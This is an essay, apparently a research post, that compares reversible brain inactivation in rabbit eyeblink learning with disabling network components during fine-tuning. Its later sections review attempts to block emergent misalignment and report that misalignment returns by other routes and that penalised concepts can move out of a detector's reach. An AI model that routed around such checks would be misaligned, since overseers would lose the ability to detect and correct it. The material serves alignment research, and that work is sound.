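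This reply works only if the researcher states the conditions, because almost anything is sufficient if the background already supplies the rest. For example, activating the Obama neuron is sufficient for recalling Obama's spouse in a model that is already treating X as a name. Yoshihara and Yoshihara suggest replacing "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", but would prefer researchers to describe exactly what each experiment showed. For the interpositus, researchers would say that destroying it abolishes the learned blink and that stimulating it with current makes even an untrained animal blink. Both statements are also true of the red nucleus.

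## Reversible inactivation: switching off part of the brain during learning

Lesion and stimulation experiments give much the same results for the interpositus and the red nucleus. In the early 1990s Thompson, David Lavond and their colleagues distinguished the two by temporarily switching each off while rabbits were learning. A rabbit without a red nucleus might form the memory during training, but it could never show it. If the experimenter only silences the red nucleus for a few days of training, the rabbit can show what it learned once the cells recover.

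### The logic of the test

The experimenter trains a naive animal for some days with one region of the essential circuit switched off, then lets the region recover, continues the training and measures the savings:

savings = 1 − (training needed now / training a naive animal needs)

Suppose naive rabbits need 400 pairings of tone and puff to reach some standard. A rabbit that still needs 400 after the region recovers has savings of 0, and one that needs 200 has savings of 0.5. A rabbit that meets the standard from the first trial has savings of 1.

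| After the region recovers | Savings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The animal performs fully at once | 1 | The region lies after the store and only helps to express the memory |
| The animal learns from the start, as if naive | 0 | The region is the store or a compulsory input to it |
| The animal learns, but faster than a naive one | Between 0 and 1 | The memory may be spread over several regions, including this one |

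The chain of three links that explained the lesion results also explains this table. Training raises *b*, the strength of the second link, from 0 to 1, but only if the second link is working and the signal reaches it. If the experimenter switches off the third link during training, *b* still rises to 1, and the blink appears as soon as the third link recovers. If the experimenter switches off the second link, *b* stays at 0. It also stays at 0 if the first link is switched off, because no signal reaches the second. An experimenter who finds no savings therefore cannot tell whether the inactivated link stores the memory or supplies input to the link that does.

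Full performance is more informative because it rules the region out as the memory's location, assuming that a silenced region cannot store anything. That assumption could be wrong, because axons from elsewhere still deliver signals to the silenced cells, and those connections might grow stronger even though the cells do not fire.

Partial savings are the hardest result to interpret, because the drug may have missed part of the region, or the animal may have learned something general, such as to sit calmly in the apparatus. Thompson and Krupa suggest inactivating different regions in turn and comparing the savings with those of animals trained without inactivation. This would give an estimate of how much each region contributes to a distributed memory.

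### The results for each region

Experimenters can switch a region off in several ways. Muscimol silences nerve cells but not the axons that pass between them, so it is the temporary counterpart of kainic acid. Lidocaine and tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, block axons as well as cells. Cooling the tissue stops its activity until it warms up again.

Thompson and Krupa describe the experiments on the first four regions below. Thompson and Steinmetz describe an experiment on the superior cerebellar peduncle that Krupa and Thompson published in 1995. The rabbits made no learned blinks while any of these regions was switched off.

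| Region switched off during training | Method and days of training | After the region recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Motor nuclei | Muscimol, 6 days; cooling, 5 days | Full performance at once |
| Red nucleus | Muscimol, 6 days; cooling | Full performance at once |
| Interpositus and the cortex above it | Muscimol, 6 days; lidocaine, 3 or 6 days; cooling, 5 days | No savings |
| White matter below the interpositus | Lidocaine, 3 days | Full performance at once |
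| Superior cerebellar peduncle | Tetrodotoxin | Full performance at once |

While the motor nuclei were off, the rabbits did not blink, even at the puff, but they had fully learned the response by the time the nuclei recovered. A rabbit therefore does not need to practise closing its eye to form the memory.

In 1993, Krupa, Thompson and Thompson silenced the red nucleus with muscimol, and Clark and Lavond cooled it. Both groups found that the rabbits had learned normally, so the red nucleus cannot be where the memory is stored. Cooling also weakened the reflex blink, but muscimol did not. Thompson and Krupa cite the cooled rabbits' normal learning, despite their weaker reflex, against critics who attributed the effects of interpositus lesions to impaired performance.

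Inactivating the interpositus had the opposite result with every method. Clark, Zhang and Lavond cooled it in 1992. In 1993 Krupa and colleagues silenced it with muscimol, and Nordholm and colleagues used lidocaine. In each case the rabbits later learned at the same rate as rabbits that had never been trained. The reflex remained normal throughout. Nordholm and colleagues tested it over a wide range of puff strengths and found that the reflex blinks were, if anything, slightly larger when lidocaine had abolished the learned ones.

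Because muscimol, lidocaine and cooling act differently, a side effect of one of them is unlikely to explain the result. Muscimol is the most informative because it leaves the fibres on their way to the cerebellar cortex working. In a 2005 experiment by Freeman and colleagues, muscimol in the interpositus prevented rats from learning to blink at a signal for the puff, but they could still learn that a signal meant no puff was coming. The rats must therefore have been able to perceive signals and learn something about them while the interpositus was silent.

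Krupa and colleagues used radioactively labelled muscimol to find out how far the drug had spread. A dose that completely prevented learning covered the upper front part of the interpositus and the cortex of lobule HVI above it, about 2 per cent of the cerebellum's volume. This figure is best read as an upper limit on the memory's extent, because the drug may also have reached cells that have nothing to do with the memory. The experiment cannot show whether the nucleus, the cortex or both hold the memory.

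Nordholm and colleagues also provided the closest comparison between two sites. They injected lidocaine either into the upper part of the interpositus or into the white matter just below it, where the nucleus's outgoing fibres run. Neither group blinked at the tone during the three days of training, but the training left no memory in the first group and a complete memory in the second. An experimenter who looked only at behaviour during training could not have told the groups apart.

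### Why a store in the brainstem does not fit

Bloedel, Welsh and Harvey had proposed that the memory is in the brainstem pathways that produce the reflex. Thompson and Krupa consider two ways this could be true.

Rabbits trained with the interpositus off show no savings once it recovers. This is evidence against the idea that the brainstem forms the memory without the cerebellum and needs excitation from the cerebellum only to express it. If that were so, the rabbits would form the memory as usual during training and show it once the interpositus recovered.

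Rabbits trained with the red nucleus switched off learn the whole response. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the cerebellum causes the brainstem to form the memory. The cerebellum influences the learned blink through the red nucleus, so if that explanation were right, switching off the red nucleus should prevent learning as completely as switching off the interpositus does.

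The case against a brainstem store thus depends on comparing the two results, because silencing the interpositus would also prevent learning if the nucleus only sent a necessary signal to a store further along. Freeman, who works in another laboratory, considers the inactivation experiments the strongest evidence for a store in the cerebellum, but only because experimenters also silenced the structures that receive its output (*Cerebellar learning mechanisms*, 2015).

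The same reasoning applies to regions that send signals to the cerebellum, such as the pontine nuclei. If even part of the memory formed there without the interpositus, rabbits trained with the interpositus off should show some savings.

### Alternatives that remain

The interpositus could still be a necessary input to a memory store elsewhere, if its signals reach that store by a route the other experiments did not block. One such route lies inside the cerebellum, where the nucleus also sends fibres up to the cerebellar cortex.

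Thompson and Krupa discuss a possible longer loop, in which the interpositus sends signals to some unknown structure, X, which helps form the memory and sends signals back to the cerebellum. Silencing the interpositus would break this loop and prevent learning. For this to fit the other results, the lidocaine below the interpositus must have blocked the fibres that produce the blink but missed those that lead to X. Thompson and Krupa think this very unlikely but possible. They also leave open a smaller role for feedback, and mention a computer model in which signals returning to the cerebellum help the rabbit time its blink.

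Inactivating the superior cerebellar peduncle with tetrodotoxin was a more thorough test, because most of the cerebellum's output leaves through that bundle. Thompson and Steinmetz acknowledge a remote possibility that the drug missed some fibres running up towards the forebrain, but they reply that trained rabbits keep the learned blink after a cut above the red nucleus. However, those rabbits had learned before the cut, so their blinks show only that a rabbit can remember the response without the forebrain. The forebrain might still help while the rabbit is learning.

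The interpositus normally inhibits the inferior olive, so silencing the interpositus also changes the climbing-fibre signals that reach the cerebellar cortex. A rabbit might then fail to learn because its error signal is abnormal, even if the lasting change normally occurs elsewhere in the loop. However, the inhibitory fibres to the olive also leave through the superior cerebellar peduncle, so blocking the peduncle should disturb the olive in much the same way. Krupa and Thompson's rabbits learned with the peduncle blocked, which is evidence against this explanation.

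### Experiments with contrary results

Welsh and Harvey reported in 1991 that rabbits could learn with the interpositus switched off. They first trained rabbits extensively to blink at a light. Then, in a single session with lidocaine acting on the interpositus region, they paired a tone with the unconditioned stimulus and mixed in some trials with the light. The rabbits stopped blinking at the light during this session, so the drug was working. When Welsh and Harvey later trained the rabbits with the tone and no drug, the rabbits responded to it almost fully from the start.

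The light trials let the experimenter check during training that the drug was working, because a rabbit that had learned to blink at the light would stop doing so. A naive rabbit has no learned blink to lose, so this check is not possible. But Thompson and Krupa object that the earlier training with the light could explain the result. A rabbit that has learned to blink at one signal usually learns to blink at another much faster. Welsh and Harvey's control rabbits, which received salt water instead of lidocaine, also did far better with the tone than naive rabbits do. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the rabbits learned about the tone while the drug was acting. Measuring that would require comparing the lidocaine rabbits with rabbits that had the same training with the light but no session with the tone before the final test.

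The position of the drug may also have mattered. According to Thompson and Steinmetz, some of the lidocaine went to the bottom of the interpositus, where the outgoing fibres leave. In Nordholm's rabbits, lidocaine just below the nucleus blocked the learned blink but not the learning. Welsh and Harvey's lidocaine may have had the same effect, in which case their result fits Thompson's account.

Nilaweera and colleagues challenged the peduncle experiment in 2006. They also injected tetrodotoxin into the superior cerebellar peduncle, but their rabbits didn't blink at the tone and didn't learn. Thompson and Steinmetz reply that Nilaweera's group used much larger doses, which could have spread to the interpositus or to the middle cerebellar peduncle, where information about the tone enters the cerebellum.

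Krupa and Thompson had tested whether tetrodotoxin spread from the peduncle to the interpositus by injecting muscimol through the same tubes. Muscimol does not affect axons, so it should do nothing in the peduncle but should abolish the learned blink if it reaches cells in the interpositus. The rabbits kept making the learned blink. If the two drugs spread about equally far, the tetrodotoxin had not reached the interpositus either. Nilaweera and colleagues did not run this control.

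Stray tetrodotoxin could explain why rabbits failed to learn in the 2006 study, but not why they learned in the 1995 study. The 1995 result is therefore harder to explain away, and the only obvious objection to it is that the drug missed some fibres. Thompson and Steinmetz go further and call the 2006 challenge somewhat irrelevant. They argue that rabbits learn with the red nucleus off, so if the memory did not form in the cerebellum, it would have to form along the axons between the interpositus and the red nucleus. This goes too far, because the peduncle also carries fibres to the inferior olive and the thalamus, and silencing the red nucleus does not test whether learning depends on them.

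*Functional properties of eyelid conditioned responses and involved brain centers* describes another experiment that its supporters count as evidence against a memory in the cerebellum. Jiménez-Díaz and colleagues injected muscimol into the posterior interpositus of cats. Both the reflex and the learned blinks became smaller, but the cats' learning curve did not change. The review concludes that the cerebellum helps the eyelid to move properly and plays no part in learning the response. In an inactivation test, however, unimpaired learning rules out only the region that the drug silenced, not the anterior part of the nucleus, where Thompson's laboratory placed the memory.

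### Inactivation before and after learning

To test whether the procedure does lasting harm, experimenters can switch the region off with the same drug before training begins and let it recover before the first session. Suppose that rabbits trained with the interpositus off formed half of the memory, but the drug also left the nucleus learning at half its normal speed. The two effects would cancel, and the rabbits would seem to have no savings. A group given the drug only before training would reveal the harm by learning more slowly than untreated rabbits.

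Switching off a region after an animal has learned a response tests whether the animal needs that region to perform it. In *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice Is Dependent upon the Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex, Cerebellum, and Amygdala*, six mice had learned to blink on 87 per cent of trials in a version of the task with a silent gap before the puff. After an injection of muscimol into the cerebellum, none made any learned blinks. Injections of a harmless dye solution had little effect (learned blinks on 77 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent beforehand).

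Reversible inactivation is a temporary lesion with the same limits as a permanent one, but unlike a permanent lesion, it can show whether a memory survives an interruption in signalling. In 1987 Mamounas and colleagues abolished the learned blink by injecting drugs that interfere with signalling between cells in the interpositus, and the blink came back when the drugs wore off. The memory therefore does not depend on uninterrupted normal signalling in the nucleus, as one would expect if it consists of lasting changes in the cells or their connections.

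Experimenters can also silence the region after a training session ends. This tests whether the brain needs the region to consolidate the memory, that is, to make what it has just learned last. The advantage of this timing, Freeman stresses, is that the animal trains with its whole brain working, so the drug cannot have stopped it from hearing the tone, feeling the puff or moving its eyelid.

Attwell and colleagues found in 2002 that rabbits given muscimol in lobule HVI after each daily session did not develop the learned blink. Giving it in the deep nuclei instead did not prevent learning. Thompson and Steinmetz suggest that the effect in HVI may be indirect, because Purkinje cells inhibit the interpositus, and silencing them may leave the nucleus overactive and disrupt consolidation there. They also mention Christian's 2004 doctoral project, in which muscimol after each of five sessions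 did not slow learning, whether it went into the cortex or the interpositus.

Silencing the cortex and the nucleus together tests the indirect explanation, because a silenced nucleus cannot become overactive. *Memory Consolidation in the Cerebellar Cortex* describes such an experiment on 39 rabbits, of which 31 received muscimol at both sites within five minutes of the end of each session and 8 received salt water. The paper concludes that consolidation involves the cortex itself. But the experimenters later tested how well each injection had worked, and found that only four rabbits, the crucial group, had fully effective injections at both sites.

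### Learned activity that comes from somewhere else

Experimenters can also inactivate one region and record from another to find out where learned activity comes from. Cells in both the interpositus and the red nucleus show the neuronal model of the blink. Chapman and colleagues showed in 1990 that the pattern passes from the interpositus to the red nucleus. When they silenced the red nucleus in trained rabbits, the blink disappeared but the pattern in the interpositus remained. When they silenced the interpositus, both the blink and the pattern in the red nucleus disappeared.

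Clark and colleagues found in 1997 that the pontine pattern also disappears when the interpositus is off. This result is harder to interpret because, as Thompson and Steinmetz note, silencing the interpositus also prevents the rabbit from learning. The pattern might therefore be missing because the rabbit did not learn, even if it normally originates elsewhere.

Cartford and colleagues avoided this problem in the same year by silencing the red nucleus, which does not prevent learning. The pontine pattern still disappeared, so rabbits can learn the response without that pattern.

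Testing whether a trained rabbit needs the pontine pattern is difficult because silencing the pontine nuclei also stops the tone signal from reaching the cerebellum. In 2000 Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the tone with electrical stimulation of the lateral reticular nucleus, another source of mossy fibres. The pontine cells still developed the pattern, and silencing the interpositus still removed it, but silencing the pontine cells had no effect on the learned blink.

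Moore and colleagues had suggested that the trigeminal region might hold a memory and send it to the cerebellum. Clark and Lavond found in 1996 that this region loses its pattern of activity when the red nucleus is switched off, although rabbits still learn normally then.

Freeman describes related evidence from the part of the thalamus that handles sound, which also lies on the tone's path. Its cells develop learned activity more slowly over training than cells in the interpositus do, and within a trial their burst of firing comes later. A direct connection runs from the interpositus to this part of the thalamus and could carry the signal. The learned activity in both places may still help the animal. Freeman suggests that the cerebellum sends these signals back to strengthen its own input from whichever stimulus best predicts the puff.

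## Training a network with one part switched off

An experimenter can run the inactivation test on a neural network by fine-tuning it with one component disabled and then restoring the component. The procedure is easy to copy, but the results mean something different than they would in a rabbit, because the error signal reaches a network's weights by a different route.

### Counting savings in training steps

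The experimenter first chooses a behaviour and a standard for having learned it, such as refusing 90 per cent of a set of dangerous requests that do not appear in the training data. Two copies of the network then start from the same weights. One copy, the naive learner, trains with every component working, and the experimenter counts the steps (updates of the weights) it needs to reach the standard. The other copy trains on the same examples for the same number of steps with one component disabled. The experimenter then restores the component and tests this copy at once. If it falls short of the standard, it continues training with the component working, and the experimenter counts the further steps.

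Suppose that the naive learner needs 400 steps, and that the experimenter repeats the procedure with three different components:

| Component disabled during training | Steps needed after restoring it | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 − 400/400 = 0% |
| B | 100 | 1 − 100/400 = 75% |
| C | 0 | 1 − 0/400 = 100% |

In a rabbit, A would be the memory's store or a necessary input to it, B might be one of several stores, and C would only help express the memory.

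The comparison with a naive learner is cleaner than in the rabbit because the two copies start out identical, but it still needs a control for general learning. Component B's savings of 75 per cent might come from learning something as simple as the layout of the answers. The experimenter can test this by training another copy, with B disabled, on answers that have the same layout but contain no refusals, and then measuring how many steps that saves when the copy learns to refuse.

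### Signal and plasticity

Most networks learn by backpropagation, in which the training program passes the error backwards through the layers, along the same connections that carried the signal forwards. Take a unit that multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w* to give *h*, which the next layer multiplies by a weight *v*. If *E* is the error signal at the output, then

change in *w* is proportional to *E* × *v* × *x*

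change in *v* is proportional to *E* × *h*

These formulas apply while the unit is working. If the experimenter sets *h* to zero, *w* no longer affects the output, so training doesn't change it. The change in *v* is also zero, because *h* is zero. Zeroing a unit's output therefore stops both its signal and its plasticity (its capacity to change). The rabbit experimenters had to assume that a silenced region stores nothing, but for a zeroed unit this follows from the formulas. With mean ablation, where the experimenter holds *h* at an average of 5, *w* stays fixed but *v* can still change. Some training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, and the experimenter has to exempt the disabled component from this.

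Silencing a compulsory output relay in a network prevents learning as completely as silencing the store, because the error signal has to travel back through that relay. In the chain of three links, *a* × *b* × *c* × tone, training raises *b* from 0 to 1 while *a* and *c* stay at 1. The change in *b* is proportional to *E* × *a* × *c* × tone, so if the experimenter silences the output link, *c* becomes 0 and *b* cannot change. In the rabbit, climbing fibres deliver the error signal to the cerebellum by a separate route, so the cerebellum could learn while the red nucleus was silent.

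The experimenter can avoid this by freezing a link, which means holding its weights fixed while it stays active and passes the error signal back. Muscimol cannot do this, because it silences the cells as well as stopping them from learning. For the three links, the savings would be:

| Link | Silenced in the rabbit | Silenced in a network | Frozen in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, the input | 0% | 0% | 100% |
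| *b*, the link that training changes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *c*, the output | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only freezing singles out *b*, and it does so only if *b* starts at exactly 0. If *b* started at 0.01, training could leave it there and raise *a* and *c* until their product reached 100.

Tools for such experiments have existed since at least 2024. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a framework for holding activations at chosen values throughout training, called artificial optogenetics, and uses it to study how a circuit forms. *Gradient Routing* (2024) instead controls plasticity, using a mask for each training example to determine which parts of the network that example may change. Its sample code blocks the error signal at a layer's output but leaves the layer's activity unchanged. Unlike freezing the layer, this also removes any error signal that would have reached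 earlier layers through it.

Masks also allow the reverse experiment, in which only one component can change during training. If the network then learns the behaviour, that component can store it, though ordinary training may store it elsewhere.

### Learning by another route

Large networks usually have many parallel paths, so training can often work around a missing component. Suppose that two weights contribute to the same output:

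output = (*u* + *v*) × input

The weights *u* and *v* both start at 0, and the training examples require an output of 1 when the input is 1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. If the experimenter disables *u*, training raises *v* to 1 instead. When the experimenter restores *u*, which is still 0, the output is correct at once and the savings are 100 per cent. By the rule used for the rabbit, *u* would have no part in storing the behaviour, even though ordinary training puts half of the change there.

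Savings of 100 per cent therefore show that a network can learn a behaviour without the component, but not that it normally does. The experimenter can detect rerouting by testing the model just before restoring the component. Rabbits with a silent red nucleus did not blink at the tone until the nucleus recovered, so they had not learned a way around it. A network that already performs the behaviour with *u* disabled has found another route. The experimenter has to learn what ordinary training does from the copy that trained with everything working, where ablating *u* would halve the output.

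Restoring a component can also hide something the network has learned. Suppose *u* starts at −1, so it opposes the behaviour, and *v* rises to 1 while *u* is disabled. After the experimenter restores *u*, the output is 0. The behaviour seems to be missing, although the network produced it while *u* was disabled.

### Removing directions during fine-tuning

The existing experiments closest to the rabbit design try to stop fine-tuning on bad examples from causing emergent misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which identifies directions in the model's activity that correspond to unwanted concepts and removes them during training. The method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*,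 confirm that the ablation is absent during the test, so the method follows the rabbit procedure as far as the first test after restoration.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a similar experiment but chose the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious. The differences in the model's activity yielded up to four directions at each of three layers. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing these directions from its activity, which also stopped error signals from passing back along them.

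After Nadaf restored the directions, none of 2,100 answers was misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate run with twice as much training, the rate was 0.024 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the rate at 27.5 per cent, but those directions probably carried much less of the model's activity, so this control does not account for how much the model used the directions removed.

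Nadaf also tried to separate the effect of the signal from that of plasticity. The directions stayed active, but a filter kept weight updates from writing along them. With the filter, 26.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without it. The simplest interpretation is that the model needs the signal in these directions to become misaligned, but training stores the change elsewhere. However, the comparison is not exact, because the filtered runs trained two kinds of weight table and the runs that removed activity trained seven. A filter that allowed updates only along the chosen directions still produced 11.5 per cent misaligned answers, so training can store some of the behaviour there.

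It is also unclear what the model learned while the directions were missing. After they were restored, it no longer gave the risky financial advice it had trained on (its score fell from 0.902 to 0). It may have learned almost nothing, or it may have learned to give bad advice through other parts, and restoring the directions may have brought back a signal for caution, like *u* at −1, that outweighed them. Nadaf tested the model only with the directions restored, so the results cannot show which happened. The score for risky advice also came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it is not independent evidence.

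Removing the same directions from an already misaligned model while it answered had a smaller effect, lowering the misalignment rate from 27.9 to 17.7 per cent. Silencing the interpositus in the rabbit abolished both learning and performance, whereas the directions in Nadaf's model seem to be essential for acquiring the behaviour but responsible for only about a third of its expression. However, removing them from a finished model may simply be a weaker intervention than removing them throughout training.

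### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues proposed almost the opposite procedure, preventative steering, in 2025. The experimenter adds a direction for an unwanted trait while the model trains and removes it before the test. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a trait of strength 3. If steering supplies all 3, training has no error to correct and leaves the weights unchanged. When the experimenter stops steering, the trait returns to 0.

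The same arithmetic predicts that steering away from a trait during training could strengthen it. If the experimenter subtracts 2, the weights have to supply 5 to reach 3, and the full 5 remains when steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt found such an effect when they fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona. Averaged over three training runs, the rate of misaligned answers was 24.2 per cent when the model was trained without steering and 49.7 per cent when it was trained with it. Steering with random directions did not raise the rate.

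In any inactivation experiment on a network, training compensates for whatever the experimenter does to the activity, and the compensation remains after the experimenter stops. Zero ablation could have the same effect if zero is far from the component's normal activity. The behaviour after restoration would then depend partly on the value the experimenter chose.

Preventative steering has had mixed results. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught a model 1,000 new facts, which made it more likely to invent facts. Steering at every layer during training brought invention back to its original level, and the model still answered 79 per cent of questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 93 per cent without steering. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered at a single layer and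 trained three models on data that strongly encouraged invention. Even at the greatest steering strength, scores for invention remained between 70 and 94.6 per cent. Steering may have worked less well in the second study because the layers and data were different.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the steering was selective. In one Qwen model, steering against invention reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, a much larger change than in invention itself. Steering may have done this partly by preventing damage, because fine-tuning on the invention data seems to have weakened refusal. Each result comes from a single training run. Preventative steering is a poor match for the rabbit test because it resembles stimulating a region throughout training more than silencing it.

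### How BLOCK-EM chooses and restrains features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) leaves the suspected features active and adds a penalty when training strengthens them. This is closer to freezing weights than to inactivating neurons with muscimol, although the penalty applies to the features' activity and not to particular weights.

They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder to describe the activity of layer 20 (of 32) as a combination of about 131,000 features. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then compared the copy's features with the original's on 44 test prompts and kept the 250 that rose most and the 250 that fell most.

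They then put each candidate through an induce-and-repair test, steering the original model in the direction of the change to see whether misalignment appeared, and the misaligned model in the opposite direction to see whether it improved. This reduced the candidates to at most 80. For each, they found the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to no more than 10 per cent, and selected a final 20 by the effects at that strength.

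Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × penalty

For a feature that had risen with misalignment, the penalty is max(0, *z* − *z*₀)², where *z* is the feature's activity in the model during training and *z*₀ is its activity in an unchanged copy that reads the same text. For a feature that had fallen, the penalty is max(0, *z*₀ − *z*)². If *z*₀ is 1 for a rising feature, an activity of 1.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 and an activity of 0.5 gives none. The number *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

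With financial advice, misaligned answers to a separate set of questions fell from 40 to 21 per cent at a *λ* of 1,000. At 100,000 they fell to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent. The same 20 features also worked in other domains. At a *λ* of 13,000, averaged over six domains, misalignment fell by 93 per cent, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the target task fell by 4.14 per cent. The target task was to give bad answers in one domain, so the models had still learned the narrow behaviour, unlike Nadaf's.

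Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most reduced it only partly. The induce-and-repair test therefore found more important features than comparing activity alone would have.

### Where misalignment returned

These results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment came back. After two passes with a *λ* of 3,000, about 32 per cent of answers were misaligned. The penalty had stayed close to zero throughout, so the behaviour must have developed in some way other than through the restrained features.

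They considered three explanations: the features might have changed meaning during training, other directions in layer 20 might have taken over their role, or the later layers might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves. The autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20's activity well, but this is weak evidence against the first explanation, because individual features could change meaning even if the overall reconstruction stayed good.

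The evidence against the later layers is stronger. Misalignment also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32. They then used activation patching on the model in which misalignment had returned. For every word this model generated, they replaced its activity at layer 20 with the original model's activity on the same text. None of the answers were misaligned or incoherent, and 2 per cent were refusals. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights were not enough to produce the behaviour. In a second patching experiment, they replaced activity only while the model read the prompt. This reduced misalignment more when done in layers before 20 than in layers after it.

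The signal for misalignment was therefore already present at layer 20. As with the patching experiment on the Eiffel Tower, this does not identify the weights that training changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched layer 20 again and found new features that could control misalignment, though less strongly than the original features. Restraining both sets of features kept misalignment lower during long training. This supports the explanation that training had strengthened other directions in or before layer 20.

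*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that when training penalises a detector's reading of a concept, the concept may move to a different direction, disappear from the layer, or persist in a nonlinear form that a simple detector misses. In most of the paper's experiments, a newly fitted linear detector could still find the concept. A penalty near zero therefore shows only that the chosen features have not grown.

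The length of training matters here, as it did for lobule HVI. The 20 features look almost indispensable for emergent misalignment after one training pass, but not after two. Nadaf's result held after a second pass, but that experiment used a different model and removed the directions entirely at three layers.

### The missing savings test

None of these experiments appears to have measured savings, as the rabbit test did. They tested models after lifting the intervention, but did not then continue the harmful training and compare the number of steps to misalignment with the number for a naive copy.

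*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) shows that this measurement is practical, although it did not involve switching any component off. Networks that had learned a set of grammatical rules underwent fine-tuning that left out some of them. The experimenters then trained these networks on the full set again and counted the steps until the missing rules returned. Relearning took longer after more fine-tuning. After the longest fine-tuning, the networks relearned some levels of the grammar more slowly than a network that started from random weights. Savings can therefore be negative, meaning that earlier training made the behaviour harder to learn.

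Nadaf's experiment would be a good place to add the test. After restoring the directions, the experimenter would continue fine-tuning on risky financial advice until, say, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned, and do the same with a fresh copy of the original model. If both needed the same number of steps, the earlier training had probably taught the restored model nothing useful. If the restored model needed far fewer, it had learned something that the first test did not reveal. Another copy, trained on good financial advice with the directions removed and then given the same test, would show how much of the reduction in steps came from learning about finance in general.

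## Minimal sets: how small the responsible part is and whether there is only one

When a part of a network passes a test of necessity or sufficiency, a smaller part or a different one might also pass. Ustaomeroglu and Qu restrained 20 features, but misalignment could still arise in other ways. Deleting one set of components will not remove a behaviour if another set can also produce it.

### Minimal sets and smallest sets

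To test whether a set of components is sufficient, the experimenter switches off everything outside it except the stated background and checks whether the behaviour still passes its threshold. A sufficient set is minimal if it fails this test when it loses any member. A necessary set is minimal if removing all of it abolishes the behaviour but removing only part of it does not.

A minimal set need not be the smallest. Suppose a behaviour needs a total of 4, and three units contribute 4, 2 and 2. The first unit is sufficient by itself. The other two also form a minimal set, because they are sufficient together but neither is sufficient alone.

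The smallest set whose removal abolishes a behaviour can also differ in size from the smallest set that can produce it. In the chain of three links from tone to blink, the only sufficient set contains all three links, yet removing any one of them abolishes the blink. If two units are duplicates, either one is sufficient, but the experimenter has to remove both to abolish the behaviour. As long as adding components never stops the behaviour, a removal abolishes it only by taking at least one member from every minimal sufficient set. Someone who has found a single circuit for a behaviour may therefore not know enough to delete it.

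### Three units, any two of which are enough

Suppose that units A, B and C contribute 3, 2 and 2 to a behaviour that needs a total of 4. A gives 5 with either B or C, and B and C together give 4, so every pair is sufficient, but no unit reaches 4 alone. The three pairs are therefore the minimal sufficient sets, and no unit is necessary, because removing one always leaves a working pair.

Assessing units one at a time is misleading here. The behaviour survives the ablation of any single unit, so all three look irrelevant. Ranking the units by contribution puts A first, but A is neither sufficient on its own nor necessary for the behaviour.

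The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, takes combinations into account. It is the difference a unit makes when it joins those already present, averaged over every order in which the units could join. A, B and C can join in six orders. The total always first reaches 4 when the second unit joins, and each unit is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6, or one third, even though A contributes more to the total.

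However, Shapley values do not reveal which sets are sufficient. If the behaviour needed all three units, or if any one of them were enough, each would still have a value of one third. Experimenters can distinguish some of these cases by removing units in pairs. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, use the measure

γ = *D*(neither) + *D*(both) − *D*(first alone) − *D*(second alone)

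where *D* is the damage from removing the units in brackets. If *D* is 1 when the behaviour fails and 0 when it survives, the results are:

| Units the behaviour needs | After losing one | After losing two | γ for each pair | Minimal sufficient sets | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Fails | Fails | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Any two | Survives | Fails | +1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Any one | Survives | Survives | 0 | 3 | 1/3 |

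A γ of 0 could also mean that the units have nothing to do with the behaviour. In the last case, the experimenter would have to remove all three to rule that out.

Testing every combination of units is the only method that always works. Each of *n* units can be in or out, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. That is 8 for three units, about a million for 20 and more than a trillion for 40. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. The list of minimal sets can also be too long to be useful. If a behaviour needed ten of 20 units and any ten would do, there would be 184,756 minimal sets.

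A common shortcut is to remove units one at a time, restoring a unit only if the behaviour fails without it. The result depends on the order of removal. Removing A first leaves B and C, whereas removing B first leaves A and C. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report different circuits for the same behaviour.

The shortcut can also stop too early when units oppose one another. Suppose the output must stay between 3 and 5, and three units contribute 4, 3 and −3. Removing the 3 alone gives 1 and removing the −3 alone gives 7, so neither removal passes. Removing both gives 4, which passes. Networks with counterweights, like those Ahmad and colleagues found, are likely to cause this problem.

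### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

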